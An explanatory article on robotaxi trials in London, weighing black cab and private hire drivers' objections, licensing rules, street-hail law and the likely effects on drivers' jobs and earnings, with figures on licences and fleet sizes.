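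### Would robotaxis be more useful where buses are scarce?

Robotaxis are most likely to reduce traffic in places with one bus an hour, where they might replace a family's second car. In central London they compete with frequent buses and the Underground. PHTM reported that Caroline Russell of the Assembly committee sees a "huge opportunity" for outer London in the Oslo model of taking people to stations. GB News mentions a suggestion to hold trials in Havering and Redbridge, in east London.

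The argument is even stronger for villages that have lost their buses, but the business case there is weaker. A car that makes five trips a day in the countryside has to recover four times as much of its fixed cost from each trip as one that makes 20 in the city, and it may have to drive several miles to each pickup. Councils would probably have to subsidise the service, as they do many rural buses.

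None of the three companies in London is known to have announced such a service in rural Britain. The nearest plan involving one of them is in eastern Switzerland, where PostAuto intends to use Baidu's cars to fill gaps in public transport. In Scotland, Stagecoach opened a self-driving bus service between Fife and Edinburgh in 2023 but withdrew it in early 2025 because too few people used it.

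## Why are black cab drivers sceptical, and how well do their arguments hold up?

Most black cab drivers who have spoken publicly expect robotaxis to struggle in London, because they doubt that the cars can cope with its streets or that passengers want them. Waymo's success in San Francisco is evidence against both claims, but it is not conclusive. The drivers' stronger arguments are that some passengers need a person's help and that robotaxis would not have to meet some of the duties that cabs must. Private hire drivers have more to lose than black cab drivers, because robotaxis offer the same kind of app-booked rides as they do.

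### The Knowledge and the cab trade

London has tested its cab drivers on their knowledge of the city since 1865. Candidates study 320 set routes and learn the streets and 6,000 places, such as pubs and theatres, within six miles of Charing Cross, according to Transport for London's *TfL sees growth in applications for world-famous Knowledge of London* (2025). In oral exams called "appearances", examiners name two places and the candidate describes the shortest route between them from memory.

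The average time to pass the Knowledge fell from 5.25 years in 2020 to three years in 2025, partly because Transport for London (TfL) shortened the gaps between oral exams. That average presumably leaves out people who give up or are still trying. Steven Fairbrass had been studying for eight years when CBS News interviewed him for *Robotaxis coming to London pose a threat to traditional cabbies*.

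In return, only black cab drivers may pick up people who hail them in the street or wait at taxi ranks. TfL regulates their fares, although booking apps often add charges outside those rules (Transport for London, 2025). Private hire firms set their own prices.

The number of cab drivers has fallen by more than a third in ten years, while the number of private hire drivers has grown. The yearly figures below come from Transport for London's *Licensing information* (2025), except those for 2026, which come from TaxiPoint's *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?* (2026) for taxis and *HUGE RISE* (2026) for private hire.

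| Licences in London | 2015/16 | 2024/25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers | 24,870 | 16,676 | 15,938 (early May) |
| Taxis | 21,759 | 14,570 | 13,676 (early May) |
| Private hire drivers | 101,434 | 106,468 | 111,263 (late July) |
| Private hire vehicles | 78,139 | 97,154 | 93,884 (late July) |

Applications for the Knowledge have recovered from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first eleven months of 2025, but not by enough to stop the decline in driver numbers. If all 1,390 people studying in November 2025 qualified within three years, the trade would gain about 460 drivers a year. It lost 740 more drivers than it gained in 2024/25.

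### The fight over Uber

Cab drivers faced similar competition when Uber arrived. They blocked streets in protest and argued that Uber's app was a taximeter, which only taxis may use in London. The High Court rejected that argument in 2015. The London Assembly noted that the number of private hire drivers rose by 22,744 in the financial year of that ruling, almost as many as the total number of taxi drivers in London.

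In September 2017 TfL decided not to renew Uber's licence. "We're getting our roads back," said David English, a cab driver (Lewis, 2017, *‘We’re Getting Our Roads Back.’ London’s Black Cab Drivers Hail Uber Ban*). Uber kept operating while it appealed, and a court gave it a new licence the following June. By November 2023 Uber was preparing to offer black cabs on its app, according to Fortune's *London’s iconic black cab drivers once resisted Uber with a passion* (2023).

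Cab drivers could reasonably conclude from this that a company promising passengers more choice can still take a lot of work from black cabs, and that a refusal from TfL may not last. The second conclusion applies less to robotaxis, because a company has no specific right of appeal if TfL refuses consent for a driverless service.

### "A solution looking for a problem"

Steven McNamara, general secretary of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, used this phrase about self-driving taxis when he spoke to Chan. Camden New Journal's *Driverless cars?* reports that he had earlier called Waymo's planned service "a fairground ride" and said the cars were a tourist attraction in San Francisco.

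London has no obvious shortage of cars for hire. Private hire drivers have complained of longer waits between bookings, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL licensed London private hire driver numbers surge past 110,000* (2026). Elly Baker, then chair of the London Assembly's Transport Committee, told the transport secretary that there was "extreme competition for fares" and that drivers were working longer days, as Highways News' *Urgent action demanded to save London’s black cabs* reported.

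But people often adopt a service their city didn't need. London already had more than 65,000 private hire drivers in 2013/14, before most of Uber's growth. In San Francisco, Waymo now provides around one in four ride-hailing trips, according to estimates reported by TaxiPoint, even though its fares there have been higher than Uber's. Novelty and tourism are unlikely to explain that many trips.

Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Chan that robotaxis would be "another choice alongside the Tube, cycling, walking". Kevin Vincent, who directs a research centre on self-driving cars at Coventry University, expected a smaller role for them. He thought they would be most useful in villages that have lost their buses, and that visitors to London would still want a driver who could answer questions.

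McNamara's argument is therefore a poor guide to whether passengers will use robotaxis, but it is reasonable to put it to officials. A passenger may prefer a robotaxi to a bus, for instance, even if the robotaxi delays everyone on the bus behind it. The Assembly committee made a similar point when it said that London should have started with its own transport problems.

### Will the streets defeat the cars?

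McNamara doubts that robotaxis will have any advantage on London's irregular street network, and wonders how they will deal with so many pedestrians. "It's virtually impossible to drive anywhere without somebody walking in front of you," he said. Tom Scullion, a cab driver for more than 30 years, told CBS News that comparing Google Maps with a cab driver was "like comparing a hot dog vendor to Gordon Ramsay".

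Scullion's comparison is about navigation, which is the easier part of the job for a computer. A satnav can compare thousands of routes in a moment, using live traffic data that no driver can memorise. The Knowledge is more useful when the data are wrong or the passenger has only a vague idea of the destination. One cab driver told the Camden New Journal that technology could not replicate a driver's "ability to think outside the box".

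Driving through a crowded street is a separate skill, and the cab drivers have better evidence on this point. The test cars in London have sometimes hesitated or blocked the road, and the companies have not published how often their safety drivers take over. McNamara also said that Waymo's cars in San Francisco "quite frequently" stop in the middle of a junction and need someone to come and restart them.

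Such failures can happen often in a city even if few passengers experience one. If one in 10,000 of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides ended with a stranded car, there would be 50 a week, enough for embarrassing videos to appear regularly. A fleet could therefore annoy other drivers and still attract plenty of customers.

A cautious car could also succeed despite being slow. Suppose a black cab takes 20 minutes and charges £25, while a robotaxi takes 25 minutes and charges £20. The cab is the better choice only for someone who would pay at least £1 for each minute saved, which is £60 an hour. Business travellers might, but many other people would not. Black cabs do have one lasting speed advantage, because they are allowed to use most bus lanes.

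### Help that a car cannot give

Frank O'Beirne, a black cab driver for 14 years, told Chan about two blind passengers going to a Chinese restaurant near Leicester Square. He parked at a cab rank and walked them across the street. The restaurant was underneath a casino, and O'Beirne was sure they could not have found it alone.

This is the drivers' best argument. In O'Beirne's story, a robotaxi could have stopped near the right address, and remote staff might have given directions over the phone, but nobody would have been there to take the passengers to the door. Passengers cannot always count on a driver's help, though. Some blind people would still prefer a car without a driver because drivers have refused their guide dogs.

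Other help that drivers give is easier to replace. In Travelling for Business' *The cabbie is the concierge*, a driver advises his passenger against one restaurant because its kitchen has changed, and recommends another. Many passengers would enjoy that conversation, but they could also find a restaurant on their phones.

Some passengers need help that only a person can give, but this does not show that enough work would remain for today's cab drivers. Suppose one trip in ten involves such help. If robotaxis took half of the other nine, drivers would lose 45% of their trips but still have to pay for their cabs. Some would leave the trade, and passengers who need help would then wait longer. Drivers cannot make up the lost income by charging disabled passengers more, because the law forbids it. The value of human help is therefore a good reason to protect some of the trade, but the market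 may not do so.

### Are the rules fair?

This complaint concerns driverless services, whose national permits would replace taxi and private hire licences. It does not apply to Uber and Wayve's supervised cars, which TfL has licensed. TaxiPoint, a trade publication, has reported concerns that London's licensing system could weaken if the government and TfL continue to share responsibility.

Some of the difference in rules is reasonable. A driverless car doesn't need to be tested on its memory of 320 routes, and it must pass a technical safety assessment that an ordinary cab does not face. But other duties have little to do with who is driving. Black cabs must be wheelchair accessible and charge regulated fares, while a robotaxi company could use cheaper cars without ramps and raise its prices at busy times. Cab drivers have a fair complaint about these differences if the company competes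 with them for the same passengers.

Private hire firms already have the same advantages, but in exchange they are not allowed to pick up people who hail them in the street. It is less clear whether robotaxis would face this ban. It comes from the licensing laws, which do not apply to a car while it provides a service under a permit, so a permit could apparently allow a robotaxi to pick up someone who hails it.

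None of the three companies plans to accept street hails. Fairbrass, the Knowledge student, thinks a driverless car would pass a person waiting in the rain because there would be no human driver to notice them. Software that can recognise a police officer's hand signals could probably learn to recognise a raised arm, so cab drivers would be safer relying on the law than on this limitation. TfL could state in its guidance that it will refuse consent for any service that accepts street hails.

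### Private hire drivers have more to lose

Robotaxis take bookings through apps, as ordinary Ubers do. Black cab drivers would still have their ranks, street hails and wheelchair passengers, but private hire drivers have no such work reserved for them, which may explain why private hire drivers seem more worried. McNamara told Londonist that cab drivers felt scepticism rather than fear, whereas the London Assembly Transport Committee heard from private hire drivers who were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". *U Londonu je počeo rat protiv robotaksija* (Matanović, 2026), a Croatian newspaper report, exaggerates the cab drivers' resistance by calling it a war in its headline.

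The unions that represent private hire drivers want different things. In July, just before Andy Burnham became prime minister, the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) asked him to pause the robotaxi plans, warning that tens of thousands of drivers could lose their jobs, according to Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*. Its members had also demonstrated in Brent, according to Morning Star's *Concerns raised about congestion and job losses from rollout of robotaxis* (2026).

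The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) wants the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, to stop driverless cars altogether. The union says in *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) that Uber has committed £10 billion to the technology while its drivers often earn less than the minimum wage after costs.

The petition exaggerates in places. It warns of hundreds of thousands of lost jobs, but London has only about 127,000 taxi and private hire drivers. All of England has 417,300 such driver licences, according to the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2026), and some drivers hold more than one. The union also links a Waymo car's collision with a nine-year-old to the company's trouble with school buses, although investigators described a child crossing the road near a school. But the union's central point does not depend on these claims. Uber would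 not have to pay a driver for a driverless trip, so it has a clear reason to replace drivers if the cars become cheap enough.

The GMB, a general union with members in the trade, calls for retraining and redeployment, and for officials to start planning before driverless services begin (GMB London, *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*). It has not asked for a ban.

### Would an extra option replace anyone?

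Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, told Chan that "we're not here to replace anyone" and that people would still take black cabs when it suited them. TaxiPoint reported that Freenow, which sells black cab rides and plans a robotaxi service with Baidu, has also said robotaxis will not replace the taxi trade. According to TaxiPoint, developers often add that the change will be gradual and create technical and operational jobs.

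Whether robotaxis take work from human drivers depends on how much the market grows. If robotaxis provide a quarter of all ride-hailing trips, human drivers have kept all their former trips only if the total has grown by a third, for example from 100 trips to 133, with robotaxis providing the extra 33. The San Francisco estimate does not show whether the total grew that much.

No known published study has measured drivers' earnings, trips or numbers in a city where robotaxis operate at scale. A good study would follow drivers in San Francisco from before Waymo opened there and compare them with drivers in similar cities without robotaxis. It would also have to account for changes in Uber's and Lyft's pay rates and for drivers who moved to other work. Uber and Lyft have the trip records it would need.

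Without that evidence, the size of the fleet gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week with just over 3,000 cars, or about 24 rides per car per day. At that rate, 1,000 robotaxis in London would provide about 167,000 rides a week. If a full-time private hire driver provides 80 rides a week, the robotaxis would do the work of about 2,100 drivers, which is less than 2% of London's licensed private hire drivers. A fleet of 10,000 would do the work of about 21,000 drivers.

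Drivers could suffer long before they lost their jobs, because many of their costs are fixed. For example, a driver who collects £900 a week and spends £350 on the car and insurance keeps £550. If robotaxis took a fifth of the driver's trips, the driver would collect £720 and keep £370, about a third less than before.

Fifteen cars are far too few to have such an effect, particularly as each still has a driver. Thomas Ableman, the former TfL director, told the Assembly committee in June that he did not expect a major effect on private hire jobs within a year, according to GB News.

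### What Uber's arrival suggests about jobs

The closest London has to a test is the growth of private hire between 2013/14 and 2015/16, when the number of private hire drivers rose by 54% and the number of taxi drivers fell by only 3%. Taxi driver numbers fell by another 10% by 2019/20, and most of the decline since 2015/16 has come after 2019/20.

Uber was therefore probably not the only cause. TaxiPoint also blames changes in travel after the pandemic, the cost of vehicles and an ageing workforce. The number of taxis has also fallen across England, by 7% between 2024 and April 2026, according to the Department for Transport.

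But drivers' earnings can fall before licence numbers do, because someone who has spent years on the Knowledge and bought a cab may keep driving for much less money. CBS News reported that cab drivers' incomes have fallen as Uber and its rivals have taken business. The number of drivers may fall only later, as people retire and fewer recruits replace them. If robotaxis have a similar effect, officials who watch only the licence figures will notice it too late.

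Recruits to the two trades also take different risks. Anshu Moorjani, who passed the Knowledge this year after five years of trying, told CBS News he was worried about "getting into a career not knowing what the future is". Private hire drivers can qualify much faster, and TfL issued 701 new licences in the last full week of July. Either the robotaxi plans had not yet put many people off, or newcomers expected to earn enough before the cars arrived in large numbers.

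### What the Mayor and the Assembly have promised

In a December 2025 answer published in TaxiPoint's *Mayor of London pledges to work with taxi trade*, Khan wrote that innovation "must not be at the expense of jobs and livelihoods", but acknowledged that driverless services could take trips from taxis and private hire cars. If they do, he can keep the promise only by limiting the services or helping drivers in some other way.

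The promise is not yet part of the rules. Drivers' jobs are not among the main targets of the transport strategy that TfL is to base its consent on, or among the five outcomes in its policy on automated vehicles. TfL could change this in the guidance it has promised companies. A low enough cap on robotaxis, an idea Khan raised in the autumn, would also give drivers some protection.

In August, Khan said that cab drivers' care for passengers "could be difficult to replicate in an automated vehicle", but that the scale and timing of any effect on the trade were uncertain. He pointed to a TfL plan to halt the decline in taxi driver numbers, according to TaxiPoint's *Mayor says London black cabs offer ‘unique service’* (2026). TaxiPoint also reported that an independent taskforce on AI and jobs, chaired by Martha Lane-Fox, is considering the effect on private hire drivers.

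The Assembly committee has gone further by asking for a "fair transition", with funding and plans to retrain drivers. Bassam Mahfouz, an Assembly member, told PHTM that TfL must make sure drivers still have "jobs to feed their families". The drivers' testimony is good evidence that they are worried, but not of how many will lose work. No one has publicly said how much a transition would cost or who would pay. Retraining 2,000 drivers at £5,000 each would cost £10 million. A charge of £1 a ride could raise that in about 14 months from a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each giving 24 rides a day.

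### What drivers have said since the launch

The first paid rides do not seem to have changed cab drivers' minds. On the day the service opened, Phil Farrelly, the driver who described the standoff near Tower Bridge, said in The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) that he was not too worried about his job. He thought robotaxis would probably work in some bigger American cities, but expected them to be "a novelty" in London. Rosie Duffield, an independent MP, was more worried for the drivers and said they were already being "steadily pushed out", according to TaxiPoint's *BACKING BLACK CABS*.

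Drivers elsewhere have had some political success. In February, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, scaled back plans to allow robotaxis outside New York City after taxi drivers objected, The Irish Times reported. In London, Elly Baker said in an October statement published by GMB London that politicians "must not be afraid to say no to robocabs" if the services could not meet all Londoners' needs.

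No black cab driver is publicly known to have switched to supporting robotaxis. Uber and Wayve's safety drivers are private hire drivers who already work with the technology. They are better placed than most people to say how often the car needs help and whether the job is a good one, but none is known to have spoken publicly about it. Their jobs as safety drivers will disappear if the driverless service succeeds, though the companies could find them other work.
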